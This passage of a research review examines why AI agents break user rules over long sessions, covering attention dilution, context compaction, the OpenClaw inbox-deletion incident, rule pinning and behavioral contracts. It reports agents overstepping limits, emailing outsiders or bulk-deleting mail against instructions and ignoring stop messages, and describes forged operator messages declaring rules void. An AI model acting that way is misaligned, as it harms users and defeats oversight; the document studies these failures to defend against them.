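One explanation Gamage considers is that commission rules, which require the model to do something, reinforce themselves when obeyed. Each reply that includes a required incident number is an example for the next. A reply without bullet points doesn't visibly demonstrate the ban on them, so only requirements gain support as the session grows.

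Part of the table fits the idea that each success makes the next more likely. Nemotron often missed all three requirements at turn 5 but met them far more reliably by turn 25. Gamage counts the poor start as evidence against this explanation, arguing that reinforcement should have produced high compliance from turn 5. But reinforcement can only begin after the model has produced some compliant responses.

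The bans fit much less well. All five leave equally little trace when the model obeys them, yet compliance with three barely changed in any model, and compliance with the ban on code blocks fell sharply only in Mistral. Bullet points more likely stand out because models habitually use them in long reports. Obedient replies also give the model a pattern to continue, such as a history of plain paragraphs. In the VerIFY benchmark, earlier replies that followed the rule made later compliance far more likely.

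The scoring also makes requirements easier to pass than bans, because one bullet anywhere in a long report breaks the ban, while one mention of the incident number satisfies the requirement. A report on an incident would probably mention its number anyway. Gamage did not adjust for reply length.

Other results don't suggest that bans are generally weaker than other constraints. In DriftBench, proposals departed from prohibitions less than from any other type of constraint, at 2.5 percent compared with 19.8 percent for resource limits. VerIFY found that compliance declined less for a group made up mostly of prohibitions than for style rules. So the experiment doesn't show that omission rules decay as a class, but it does show that particular bans can fail while required text keeps appearing. Compliance with one kind of rule is therefore not a reliable sign of compliance with the other.

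The results for bullet points are also weak evidence about security rules. Gamage argues that "never use bullet points" has the same structure as a ban on disclosing credentials, but the experiment did not test any security rules. The formatting rules were chosen to have no overlap with safety training, whereas a model may have been trained to protect secrets. Models also tend to write lists but have no general tendency to email outsiders.

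### Does the rule get too little attention?

Gamage favors a different explanation, attention dilution. Attention is how a language model draws on earlier text. For each new token, the model gives every token before it a weight, and the weights add up to one. If the weights were equal, a rule of *P* tokens followed by *t* more would receive *P*/(*P* + *t*) of the total weight. For a 30-token rule, that is 9 percent after 300 tokens and 0.3 percent after 10,000.

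Accurate recitation is consistent with this account. The prompt "List your instructions" directs the model to the rule, but a request for a recipe does not. A rule could therefore be easy to retrieve on demand and still have little influence on an ordinary reply.

Real models don't spread their attention evenly, so the size of the effect has to be measured. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measured it in small models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment takes two prompts that differ, for example, in one word or in language, adds the same human-written text to both, and compares the model's internal states as that text continues. Because the added text is identical, any remaining difference must come from the prompts. In the deeper layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to *t* raised to a power between −0.55 and −0.7,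 where *t* is the length of the added text. When the text was ten times longer, about 20 to 28 percent of the difference remained.

Xiang then increased the model's attention to the prompt as the text grew. In one model's last layer, this lowered the exponent from 0.65 to 0.25, so the prompt's influence faded much more slowly. A placebo boost of equal strength lowered it only to 0.53. This is causal evidence that dilution weakens a prompt's influence, though the full boost also made the model worse at predicting text. A milder boost made models follow instructions somewhat more often, but they also began to echo the instruction in their replies. In multi-turn conversations, the improvement was only a trend. It is still unclear whether dilution explains why much larger assistants break rules.

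Other evidence for the account is mostly correlational. Lin and colleagues found that one speech model, Step-Audio 2 mini, gave about 8.5 percent of its attention to the style instruction in the first turn and 0.6 percent in the fourth, as its compliance fell. But that share would shrink as any conversation grew, even if the model complied. Of the models tested, Step-Audio 2 mini also most often failed to recite the instruction. The models that recited it almost perfectly are proprietary, so the researchers could not inspect their attention.

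Attention weights can mislead. Xiang found that trained models put much of their attention on tokens that carry no information specific to the prompt, such as its first token. *HIPO* (2026), which trains models to prioritize the system prompt, reports that attention shifted toward that prompt, but cautions that attention weights are not strict causal proof.

*Rhea* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader version of the attention account. It attributes the failures to dilution, to "attention pollution", in which early errors spread through later turns, and to "attention drift", a shift of focus from standing instructions to the matter at hand. Its evidence is scores for the models' replies, which can't show what happened inside the models. Pollution could equally be described as a model copying its own mistakes, and drift as a model responding mainly to the current task, so a decline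 in those scores doesn't favor attention over other causes.

Gamage's own data give mixed support for dilution. Across 4,004 trials, prompt length in tokens predicted failure and the number of turns did not, as dilution would suggest. But neutral padding did much less harm than the cloud tools. It accounted for 38 percent of the extra failures in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none in Llama 3.3 70B, so the content of the added text mattered more than its length. Because the cloud tools also supplied much of the variation in prompt length, the link between token count and failure may partly reflect their content.

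Those two models are the only ones that received the padding, and neither has results for individual rules. Mistral, the main example, can be compared only with and without the cloud tools, which add 10,000 tokens to the prompt. At turn 5, compliance with the bullet-point rule was 50 percent with the tools and 73 percent without them. The figures were identical at turns 10 and 13, and at turn 16 the longer prompt did slightly better, 43 percent against 33. Small differences mean little with 30 trials per figure, but if prompt length had caused the decline, compliance should have stayed lower with the longer prompt.

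### Habits, earlier replies and the current task

Three other causes could also lead models to break rules they can still recite. One is that the model imitates its own earlier replies. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this on long, multi-step tasks by varying the share of wrong answers in the history. When models were compared at the same later turn, they made more errors if the history contained more errors. Accuracy still declined somewhat when the history was fully corrected, and the paper attributes this remaining decline to length. Larger models were no less prone to copying their mistakes, but Qwen3 models stopped doing so when they reasoned before answering.

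*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) kept the question the same and varied how the model had behaved just before it. Llama 3.1 tended to repeat refusals and flattery, but was much less likely to repeat hallucinations. But removing a model's own words doesn't always help. When *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced earlier replies with short neutral ones, scores rose by 22 points on tasks that involved actions and fell by 13 on coding. There was still an overall effect when the replacements were as long as the originals, so it wasn't due to a shorter prompt.

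Models may also break rules because they return to default behavior learned in training. The speech models in *Style Amnesia* maintained a happy or neutral tone and a North American accent much better than other styles. Lin and colleagues found that most of the models also produced these defaults in conversations with no instruction about tone or accent. A model can therefore appear to keep following a rule that matches its default, even if the rule has no effect. The drift of role-playing models toward their ordinary manner fits the same explanation.

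Models may also break a rule because the current task competes with it. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) combined formatting rules with benchmark problems in more than 8,000 prompts. Having to solve a problem lowered compliance by 2 to 21 percent, even without a long dialogue. Compliance fell most for rules about the end of the reply, by up to 50 percent, which resembles Qwen's trouble with the audit tag. It fell comparatively little for bans. Adding formatting rules also hurt problem-solving, and one model's accuracy on a set of math problems fell from 93 to 27 percent.

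DriftBench also supports this cause, because pressure lowered compliance more than the same number of turns of "Continue" did. When each turn was judged separately, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite departed from the brief in 42 percent of pressured runs at turn 1, before any pressure, then in 79 percent at turn 2 and 87 percent at turn 5. Most of the increase came with the first request for improvement. Kruthof doubts that deference to the latest message fully explains the drift, since models given identical requests differed widely, but that may be because some models defer more readily than others.

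*Drift No More?* (2025) likewise found that drift settled at a stable level, which counts against the idea that drift keeps getting worse. This doesn't identify a cause, because dilution also slows as a conversation grows and each new turn adds a smaller fraction to the total.

To separate these causes, an experiment has to vary one and hold the others fixed.

| Suspected cause | What to vary | Result that would support it |
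|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Amount of neutral text after the rule | More text lowers compliance, and a boost to the rule's attention restores it |
| Imitation | Whether earlier replies obey the rule | Obedient replies raise compliance at the same length |
| Trained habit | Direction of the rule, such as "always use bullet points" | Only the rule that opposes the default decays |
| Current task | The final request | Compliance changes with the request, even in a short conversation |

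Researchers have carried out parts of this program, but in different models and with different rules. The causes may also act together. By turn 25 of the Mistral sessions, the user had asked for a long report, a task in which the model probably tends to use bullet points. The rule against them was 23 turns old, and the model may already have broken it in several replies. Gamage leaves to future work a rerun in which every earlier reply obeys the rules, which would show how much of the fall from 73 to 20 percent came from the model copying its own violations.

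## Does a rule survive when the conversation is summarized, and does repeating it help?

The harness can restore a rule that compaction removes from the prompt, and researchers have proposed several ways to do this. These methods work very well for that purpose, but less well when the model breaks a rule that is still in the prompt.

### How compaction removes a rule

Products differ in the details, but compaction that uses a summary generally goes like this:

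1. The harness compares the length of the prompt with a token budget.
2. If the prompt is over budget, the harness selects an older stretch of the conversation. It often leaves the system message and the latest messages alone.
3. It sends that stretch to a language model, which need not be the one that runs the assistant, and asks for a short summary that will let the work continue.
4. It puts the summary in place of the original messages and calls the assistant's model again.

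From then on, the summary is the model's only source for the older messages. When the conversation outgrows the budget again, the harness summarizes that summary together with newer messages, so a rule has to survive every round. Some harnesses skip the summary and drop the oldest messages, which is where users tend to state their rules.

A summary meant to keep the work going will favor open tasks, recent results and the names of files and people over a standing rule. The user stated the rule long ago, it may not have come up since, and it matters only if a later request conflicts with it, which can't be predicted when the summary is written. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a rule against emailing anyone outside the company. When the user asks it to send a draft contract to an outside lawyer, the agent refuses and routes the contract internally. After several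 thousand more tokens of work, the harness compacts the conversation into a summary that covers the state of the task but not the rule. When the user asks again, the agent sends the contract to the lawyer.

### Violations before and after a summary

Chen tested this with a benchmark called ConstraintRot. In each episode, the agent receives a rule, works through a long series of harmless turns, and then gets a request it can fulfill only by breaking the rule. The request includes all the information the agent needs, so a refusal can't be due to missing information. A program checks the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect, such as an outside address in the recipient field.

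The main experiment covers seven models, nine tasks and seven conditions, with three repetitions of each combination, for a total of 1,323 episodes, or 189 per condition. No model broke the rule while it was in view. After one compaction, models broke it in 30 percent of episodes, with rates ranging from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Agents that had never received a rule took the forbidden action 47 percent of the time.

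DeepSeek did worse after compaction than with no rule at all (59 percent against 37). Chen suggests that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, but the difference is six episodes out of 27 and could easily be chance.

To find out whether the missing rule was responsible, Chen had an LLM judge read 405 compacted prompts from five of the models. The rule survived in 90 of them, and the agents broke it in none of those episodes. It was missing from the other 315, where the violation rate was 38 percent. Some of these episodes included deliberate attempts to make the summarizer leave the rule out, which can succeed even against models whose summaries otherwise keep it. The judge isn't perfectly reliable, since a simple keyword search agreed with it in only 83 percent of the cases both covered, but the search produced nearly the same split.

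That comparison alone could mislead, because the rule may have survived mostly in easier tasks or with models that follow rules more reliably. A smaller experiment with GLM-5.1 avoids this problem. The model broke the rule 60 percent of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. It also never broke the rule in an uncompacted conversation of 5,900 tokens, so length did not cause the violations.

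Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows the violation rates, each based on 15 episodes.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's clean record in the main experiment evidently came from its own summaries, because it broke the rules about half the time when it worked from another model's summaries. The summarizer matters more than the agent, but the agent matters too, since Claude broke far fewer rules than DeepSeek when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries. Chen therefore goes a little too far in concluding that violations depend on the summarizer and not on the agent. Few users know the summarizer exists, and a developer who switches to a cheaper one could make an assistant much worse at keeping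 rules without changing the assistant's own model.

Shorter summaries are also more likely to drop the rule. As Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 percent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 percent. The main experiment also used a tight limit, so its 30 percent figure probably overstates the risk in a product that allows long summaries. But that figure is for a single compaction, and a long session may go through several. In a test of repeated compaction, violations reached 78 percent after four rounds.

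Chen also tried the memory components of existing agent frameworks, with 20 episodes each. With the summarizer from LangMem, a memory library, DeepSeek broke the rules in 95 percent of episodes and GLM in 70 percent. One component of Microsoft's AutoGen keeps only the most recent messages, so it always dropped the rule, and DeepSeek violated it every time. A strategy that kept the oldest and newest messages had no violations, because the rule was in the oldest turn.

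### Company rules, safety norms and where the rule is stored

Five of the nine tasks involve what Chen calls soft rules, which forbid something that would be normal elsewhere. The other four involve hard safety norms, which models tend to follow without being told. The table shows how many percentage points compaction added to the violation rate for each.

| Rule | Type | Increase |
|---|---|---|
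| Write emails only in English | Soft | 67 |
| No email outside the company | Soft | 62 |
| Send status reports only through the approved channel | Soft | 43 |
| No purchase above $100 | Soft | 43 |
| Deploy only to the approved region | Soft | 33 |
| Do not delete production data | Hard | 14 |
| Do not read secret keys | Hard | 10 |
| Do not disclose a customer's Social Security number | Hard | 0 |
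| Do not disable audit logging | Hard | 0 |

The average increase is 50 points for the soft rules and 6 for the hard ones. Training explains the difference. A model that has learned to protect Social Security numbers will refuse to disclose one even without a rule in the prompt, but it could not have learned from training which email domain belongs to the user's company. A developer who tests an agent only on familiar safety norms could therefore wrongly conclude that compaction does no harm.

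Most rules that users set for themselves are soft. The nine tasks did not include "Delete nothing until I confirm", but deleting old email is ordinary work for an assistant, so little else would stop a model that has lost the rule.

The effect of compaction can also depend on how a rule reaches the model. In a test with three models and the five soft rules, compaction did not increase the violation rate when the rule was in the system message, which the harness preserved. The rate rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user, 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory and 33 when it arrived in a tool's output. The company that built the product usually controls the system message, and a rule that a user types into the conversation goes through the channel where violations increased most.

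### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue's case is the best-known example of an agent apparently losing a rule this way. Goldman (2026) covered it for Fortune in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* on February 23, the day the story spread. Yue had tried OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a small test inbox for weeks before pointing it at her real inbox and asking it which messages it would archive or delete, with the instruction "don't action until I tell you to".

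The agent began to delete old messages in bulk. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes the accompanying screenshots. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, but it kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and ended the processes there.

Accounts differ on how much the agent deleted. Goldman writes that it deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of messages. Both rely on what Yue posted, and TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* notes that the outlet could not independently verify what happened to the inbox.

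The cause is less certain than the deletions. Yue's explanation, that compaction lost her instruction, fits Chen's results well, but the screenshots can't confirm it because they show the agent's commands, not its prompt. TechCrunch suggests the agent may instead have gone back to its instructions for the test inbox. A leftover "be proactive" instruction is another possible cause. Yue had removed every one she could find from the agent's files, but according to Windows Central she wrote that she might have missed something and hadn't worked that part out yet.

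Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the stop messages, since they were new. Perhaps the harness didn't pass them to the model while it was busy. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* mentions that readers told Yue about OpenClaw's built-in stop command, the plain word "stop". None of the messages in her screenshots was exactly that word.

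When Yue later asked the agent about it, the agent acknowledged violating her instruction. This is poor evidence that it still had the instruction at the time of the violation, because her question had apparently brought the matter up again. The agent then added the rule to MEMORY.md, a file whose contents survive compaction, according to Tom's Hardware.

### Pinning the rule

OpenClaw's memory file is a simple kind of pinning. In Chen's version, the harness copies each rule into a buffer that it never compacts. After every compaction, the harness inserts the rules into the prompt word for word and checks that the new prompt contains them. This doesn't change the model or its tools.

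Pinning the rule brought violations back to zero for all seven models. A pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, less than half a percent of a 10,000-token history. In a smaller comparison, putting the rule in the system message worked equally well, though this option requires access to that message. A prompt that only told the model to distrust outside content did not help (violations were 43 percent, compared with 40 percent with no remedy), because it couldn't restore a rule that was already gone.

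Pinning a rule so that it keeps reappearing did not make agents overcautious in Chen's test. The test used requests that the rules allowed, such as an email to a colleague or a purchase below the limit. Agents with pinned rules completed 99 percent of these requests, compared with 90 percent for agents that had the rule only in its original place.

Pinning also worked when Chen buried the relevant rule among 15 others. It sometimes failed when a recent message was made to look like it came from the operator and stated that the pinned rules no longer applied, and violations rose from zero to 17 percent. A label saying that nothing in the conversation could override the rules reduced this to 10 percent, a difference of about four episodes out of 60. Chen attributes the failures to the model receiving everything as text, which means it cannot reliably distinguish a real policy change from an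 imitation. The harness is better able to tell them apart because it can track whether a message came from the user or from a web page. It could accept changes to the pinned list only from the user, which would come close to the separate, trusted channel that Chen recommends.

### Repeating the rule

Pinning restores a rule after compaction. A harness can also repeat a rule that is still in the prompt, since a recent copy may influence the model more than an old one.

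Gamage proposes timing these reminders by a model's "safe turn depth", the turn at which its compliance with a rule falls to 50 percent. Gamage recommends repeating the rules before that turn, or ending the session. In the experiment on omission rules, the safe turn depth for the ban on bullet points was 10.6 for Mistral Large 3 and 7.1 for Qwen 3.5.

The term "safe" depth is misleading because the model already breaks the rule half the time at that depth. The figure also changes with the contents of the prompt. Qwen's 7.1 matches the sessions without extra tool definitions. With those definitions, its compliance was only 10 percent at turn 5, so it had no safe depth. Gamage writes that re-injection restores compliance, but none of the three versions of the experiment included a reminder. If a reminder only returned Mistral to its turn 5 compliance, the model would still use bullet points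 in about a quarter of its reports.

*SEQUOR* found that models recovered each time a rule was replaced, which is some indirect evidence that reminders help. Zhu and Yuan tested reminders directly by restating the rule after each of the 79 failures in their main experiment and asking the model to resume full compliance. The model recovered fully in 49 cases, or 62 percent, and showed no improvement in 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounts for much of the shortfall, but the other models recovered fully in only 24 of 32 cases.

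In Structured State Anchoring, a more elaborate method from the same paper, the harness lists the active rules at the front of the prompt on every turn, rewrites each rule as a testable condition, and checks the finished reply, with up to two retries. The table shows the share of replies at turn 12 that both followed the rule and answered the question.

| Model | No remedy | Reminder | Structured State Anchoring |
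|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0% | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 96.0% | 97.6% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 65.6% | 78.4% |

GPT-5.4 and Qwen had little room to improve, so their gains are too small to mean much. Gemini gained 24.4 points but still failed more than a fifth of the time.

Zhu and Yuan attribute 62 percent of the recovery to the list of rules, 14 percent to the testable conditions and 24 percent to the check with retries, which tests the reply after the model has written it. They call these shares of "lost compliance", but they must be shares of the improvement, because they add up to 100 percent and Gemini recovered only about half of what it had lost. The full method used 18 to 47 percent more tokens and took between a third longer and twice as long. The list alone used about 13 percent more tokens.

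### What a rule in the prompt achieves

A model can follow a user's rule only if the rule is in its prompt or the model can get it from somewhere else. Chen showed this clearly in an experiment that removed the rule from a summary and then put it back. Agents without the rule still avoided the forbidden action in 62 percent of episodes, but they did so because of their training or by chance, and would presumably have behaved the same way if the user had set the opposite rule.

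Having the rule in the prompt is not enough, however. Reminders did not fix all of the failures that Zhu and Yuan found, most of which involved rules the model could still recite. Chen found no violations with the rule in view, probably because the tasks were easier in this respect. Chen's agents faced one request that plainly conflicted with one short rule, and they only had to decide whether to make a tool call. Many of the rules in Zhu and Yuan's benchmark apply to the wording or form of every reply, where a model can slip without facing a clear decision.

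Chen found no violations in 189 episodes, but at 95 percent confidence the true violation rate could still be as high as about 1.6 percent.

Pinning therefore protects a rule from compaction but leaves it at the prompt-only level. For the email rule, pinning is a simple precaution that makes violations much rarer. It also spares the user an agent that keeps attempting emails that the harness has to block. For a rule like "Never sound condescending", which code can't easily test, pinning may be most of what a harness can do.

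### Storing the right rules

All of these remedies need a correct list of rules, which the researchers supplied in the experiments. A real harness has to find the rules in what the user writes, and Chen's method works only for rules it can extract and quote.

Rhea, the method behind the broader attention account in the previous section, stores lasting instructions separately from the rest of the conversation. In a newer version of the paper, *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shortens the name to REA, a small language model decides whether each user message contains a lasting instruction. If it does, the harness stores the message in an instruction memory and includes it in every later prompt. The harness includes other earlier exchanges in full, in compressed form or not at all, depending on how closely they resemble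 the current question.

On a test of lasting instructions, Mistral 7B scored 5.76 for adherence with the plain conversation and 8.18 with the full method. When Hong and colleagues removed the instruction memory but kept the selection of earlier exchanges, the score dropped to 1.95. Selecting exchanges by topic discards rules for much the same reason that summarizing does. An instruction to begin every reply with the letter O is unrelated to a question about sports, so the harness leaves it out.

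The recognizer caught 89 percent of the lasting instructions in a set of 418 messages, but only 62 percent of the messages it flagged were lasting instructions. Misses hurt adherence more than false alarms did. Adherence fell to about 2.0 when the researchers removed all the true instructions from the memory, but only to about 7.7 when they added one ordinary message. These results come from a 7-billion-parameter model, the largest size the paper tested, so the size of the benefit for today's assistants is unknown.

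A harness also has to detect when the user changes or withdraws a rule. Zhu and Yuan tested 35 conversations in which this happened. Given only the conversation, the models wrongly followed the old rule once. When the harness kept inserting the old rule, they followed it in 26 cases (74.3 percent). In one of these, the user had changed the required last word of each reply from END to DONE, and the model went back to END. When the harness inserted an updated list of rules, no model followed the old one. A reminder can therefore override the user's more recent instruction, and a harness that keeps inserting a withdrawn rule may do more harm than one that inserts no rules.

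REA is exposed to this problem because its instruction memory *M* only grows. After each user message *u*, *M* becomes *M* ∪ *I*(*u*), where *I*(*u*) is the message if the recognizer flags it and is empty otherwise. If the user withdraws a rule, the old instruction stays in memory, and the message canceling it is added only if the recognizer flags it.

For a rule like "Delete nothing until I confirm", the harness has to protect both the rule and the user's confirmations from compaction. If it pins only the rule, a summary may omit a confirmation or leave unclear which messages it covered, and the model then has no reliable record of what the user has approved.

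## Can a user's constraint be written as a contract?

Pinning keeps the user's sentence in the prompt, but ordinary code can't test a tool call or a reply against a sentence. Someone first has to turn the sentence into a condition a program can evaluate, and decide when the condition applies and what happens if it fails. Software engineers record such decisions in contracts, and in 2026 several researchers proposed contracts for AI agents. All four example rules can be written as contracts, but the user's words supply only a small part of each one.

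### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced the notation {P} C {Q} to describe what a piece of code, C, does. P and Q are conditions. The triple is true if, whenever P holds before C runs and C finishes, Q holds afterwards. For example, a programmer can prove {balance ≥ 50} withdraw 50 {balance ≥ 0} from the code alone, because subtracting 50 from a number that is at least 50 leaves at least zero.

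Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, later turned the idea into a method called design by contract. P becomes a precondition, which the caller must ensure, and Q becomes a postcondition, which the called routine must ensure in return. Meyer added the class invariant, a condition that holds before and after every routine that other code can call. A routine may break it while running, so a class invariant is weaker than a condition that must hold at every step.

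Suppose C is a call to a language model, P is the condition that the 100-word rule is in the prompt, and Q is the condition that the reply has at most 100 words. Nobody can prove this triple from the code, which only sends a prompt and accepts whatever text comes back. But the contract can cover the model together with a program that counts the words and withholds any reply over 100. Then Q becomes "every delivered reply has at most 100 words", and the proof depends only on the counting program. Hoare's triple doesn't guarantee that C finishes, and this contract likewise holds even if the model never writes a short enough reply and the user gets nothing.

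### Who is responsible when a rule fails?

Engineers who build systems from many parts use assume-guarantee contracts, which separate what a component needs from what it promises. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, apply them to AI agents in a monitor called ContrAgent. A contract has a set of variables, an assumption *A* about the component's environment and a guarantee *G* about the component. *A* and *G* each stand for a set of possible behaviors. A component *M* satisfies the contract if each of its behaviors either belongs to *G* or falls outside *A*:

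behaviors of *M* ⊆ *G* ∪ not-*A*

In their example, an agent issues refunds. The contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorization information and guarantees that the agent refunds no more than the authorized limit.

For the email rule, the assumption could be that the company directory is correct, and the guarantee could be that the harness sends email only to addresses in it. Suppose a message reaches a former contractor. If the directory still listed that person, the assumption failed, and whoever maintains the directory has to correct it. If the harness didn't check the BCC field, the guarantee failed, and the harness needs fixing. A log that recorded only "rule broken" might lead a developer to rewrite the prompt, which would fix neither problem.

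The separation has a drawback, because a component's guarantees no longer apply once an assumption fails. A vendor could list "the model follows its instructions" as an assumption and would then never be at fault. The component should therefore include both the model and the harness. The user suffers the same leak whether an assumption or a guarantee failed, so it makes sense that Xiao and colleagues' monitor blocks an action that permanently violates either. They grade finished sessions more leniently, because by their definition an assumption that fails near the end of a session excuses a guarantee that the agent broke at the start.

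### Contracts that hold with a certain probability

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts design by contract to components that sometimes fail. A contract is a tuple (*P*, *I*_hard, *I*_soft, *G*_hard, *G*_soft, *R*):

- *P* is a set of preconditions on the state before the agent starts.
- *I*_hard and *I*_soft are invariants, which test the state at every step.
- *G*_hard and *G*_soft are policies, which test each action, such as spending limits or banned tools.
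- *R* is a recovery mechanism, which assigns corrective actions to a broken soft rule in a given state.

A single violation of a hard rule breaches the contract, but an agent may break a soft rule temporarily if it returns to compliance soon enough. The email and deletion rules would be hard policies because they concern actions. The word limit and the ban on condescension would probably be soft invariants, since Bhardwaj's examples of these include a professional tone.

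The central definition is (*p*, *δ*, *k*)-satisfaction. Let *C*_hard(*t*) be the share of hard rules that the agent satisfies at step *t*, and *C*_soft(*t*) the share of soft rules. Over a session of *T* steps that starts with its preconditions met, the agent must satisfy two conditions:

1. Pr[*C*_hard(*t*) = 1 for every *t* from 0 to *T*] ≥ *p*
2. Pr[for every *t* with *C*_soft(*t*) < 1 − *δ*, there is a *t*′ from *t* to min(*t* + *k*, *T*) with *C*_soft(*t*′) ≥ 1 − *δ*] ≥ *p*

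With probability at least *p*, no hard rule fails during the session. Also with probability at least *p*, whenever the share of satisfied soft rules falls below 1 − *δ*, it recovers within *k* steps.

The hard condition is stricter than an average over replies because it applies to the whole session, but it is weaker than an invariant, which must hold in every possible run of the system. Bhardwaj suggests a *p* of at least 0.99 for safety-critical uses. At 0.99, an assistant used for one session a day could email an outsider in three or four sessions a year without breaching the probabilistic contract.

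The probability also depends on which sessions occur. A follow-up paper, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), therefore gives every reliability certificate a scope, which specifies the mix of tasks, the model versions and the arrangement of agents. The certificate does not apply outside that scope, so it expires when the vendor upgrades the model. It also provides little assurance against an attacker, who can choose the inputs that were rare in testing.

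An agent can meet the soft condition and still break rules often. With ten soft rules and *δ* = 0.1, it can break the same rule at every step, because it still satisfies the required 90 percent. If that rule is the one the user cares about, the contract gives no protection. With *k* = 3, an agent can break its soft rules in three replies out of four, as long as it complies in the fourth.

Recovery can also make the probability of compliance look better than it is. Bhardwaj considers an agent that complies with probability 0.99 at each of 100 independent steps, and a recovery mechanism that repairs 95 percent of violations. The chance of a session with no violations is 36.6 percent, while the chance that recovery repairs every violation is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 95 percent. The second figure may be the one that matters to the user if "repair" means that the next reply is short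 again, but the first is the one that matters if the violation was an email that has already left the company.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the stronger kind of guarantee. The agent submits tool-call requests with proposed proofs, and a gatekeeping program admits only calls that keep the contract. A theorem establishes that once a contract starts, the run satisfies it at every instant until the contract closes, whatever the agent submits. This guarantee is not probabilistic, but it assumes, among other things, that formal models correctly describe what each operation can do. If a tool has an effect that its model omits, the theorem no longer covers the run.

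### Did contracts make agents comply?

Bhardwaj tested the framework on seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, with a 12-rule contract for a financial adviser. Each model had 60 conversations of six turns. In half of them, the prompt contained the rules, a monitor checked each reply, and the model got one retry after a soft violation. The other half had no rules, monitor or retries. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies. The table shows averages across the seven models.

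| | With contract | Without contract |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hard rules satisfied | 97.3% | 96.1% |
| Share of soft rules satisfied | 82.9% | 98.2% |
| Soft violations per session | 6.15 | 0.10 |

The models broke the soft rules about 60 times as often when they had been told the rules. Bhardwaj calls this a "transparency effect" and argues that the contract revealed violations that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. That would make sense if nobody had checked the sessions without a contract, but Bhardwaj also states that the same evaluator scored both groups against the same rules. If so, either the contract made the models worse at following soft rules or something else made the scores incomparable.

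The follow-up paper supports the second possibility. Bhardwaj and colleagues caution that the baseline detects almost no soft violations "by construction", so the difference reflects the value of having a way to detect them. Their explanation conflicts with the original description of the scoring. Either way, the experiment gives no evidence that a contract improves compliance with soft rules.

Two models satisfied significantly more hard rules with a contract. Mistral Large 3 rose from 83.8 to 88.2 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 from 91.4 to 94.6 percent. The gain may come entirely from stating the rules in the prompt, because only the group with a contract saw them, and the monitor logged hard violations without blocking them or asking for a retry. These percentages are shares of rules satisfied, not estimates of *p*. Even with the contract, Mistral averaged 4.23 hard violations per session,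 and a single violation is a breach.

Another experiment removed parts of the contract to see which ones mattered. Removing recovery lowered a composite reliability score by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, but successful recovery is part of that score. The number of soft violations was the same with and without recovery in all four models tested (e.g. 6.07 per session for GPT-5.2), even though Bhardwaj describes the sessions as independent.

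In 12-turn sessions, Bhardwaj tracked a drift score that combines rule violations with changes in the agent's mix of actions. The theory predicts that enforcement holds drift near a stable level. GPT-5.2's score stayed around 0.083 for eight turns, then doubled to 0.169 by turn 12, so the sessions were too short to show whether it would settle. Sessions without a contract had no drift score, so the results can't show whether the contract reduced drift.

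The definitions are more useful than these results. They let a developer state precisely how much failure is acceptable, even if the experiments don't establish that the enforcement library keeps failures within that limit.

### Contracts for budgets and for behavior

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) concerns how much an agent may consume. It opens with two agents that got stuck asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Each contract has seven parts: inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resource limits, time limits, success criteria and termination conditions. When an agent delegates work, the budgets it hands out cannot exceed its own. Ye and Tan report 90 percent lower token use in iterative workflows and no violations of this budget rule.

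Budgets suit contracts because a program can count tokens, calls and dollars without interpreting any text, but the contract must be clear about whether reaching the limit is a violation. Ye and Tan define a budget as satisfied when consumption is at most the limit, but their contract becomes "violated" when consumption reaches the limit, so an agent that uses exactly its budget both satisfies and violates it. When a user writes "about 100 words", it is unclear for a much wider range of values whether the limit has been met.

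Their contracts also have a life cycle, which most of the other proposals lack. A contract goes from drafted to active, and then ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated by an outside signal. A user's rule needs to be able to expire or be terminated, but the other two endings fit it badly. An assistant never finishes complying with "never email anyone outside the company". A persistent constraint also has to remain active after a violation, so one overlong reply should not release the assistant from the word limit.

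*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) describes a five-part contract for company agents:

- the context, including the caller's authority and the evidence the agent needs
- the request or event that triggers the work
- a set of acceptable outcomes, instead of one correct answer
- a verdict procedure, which combines code checks with graded judgments
- an operating envelope of cost and time limits and absolute prohibitions

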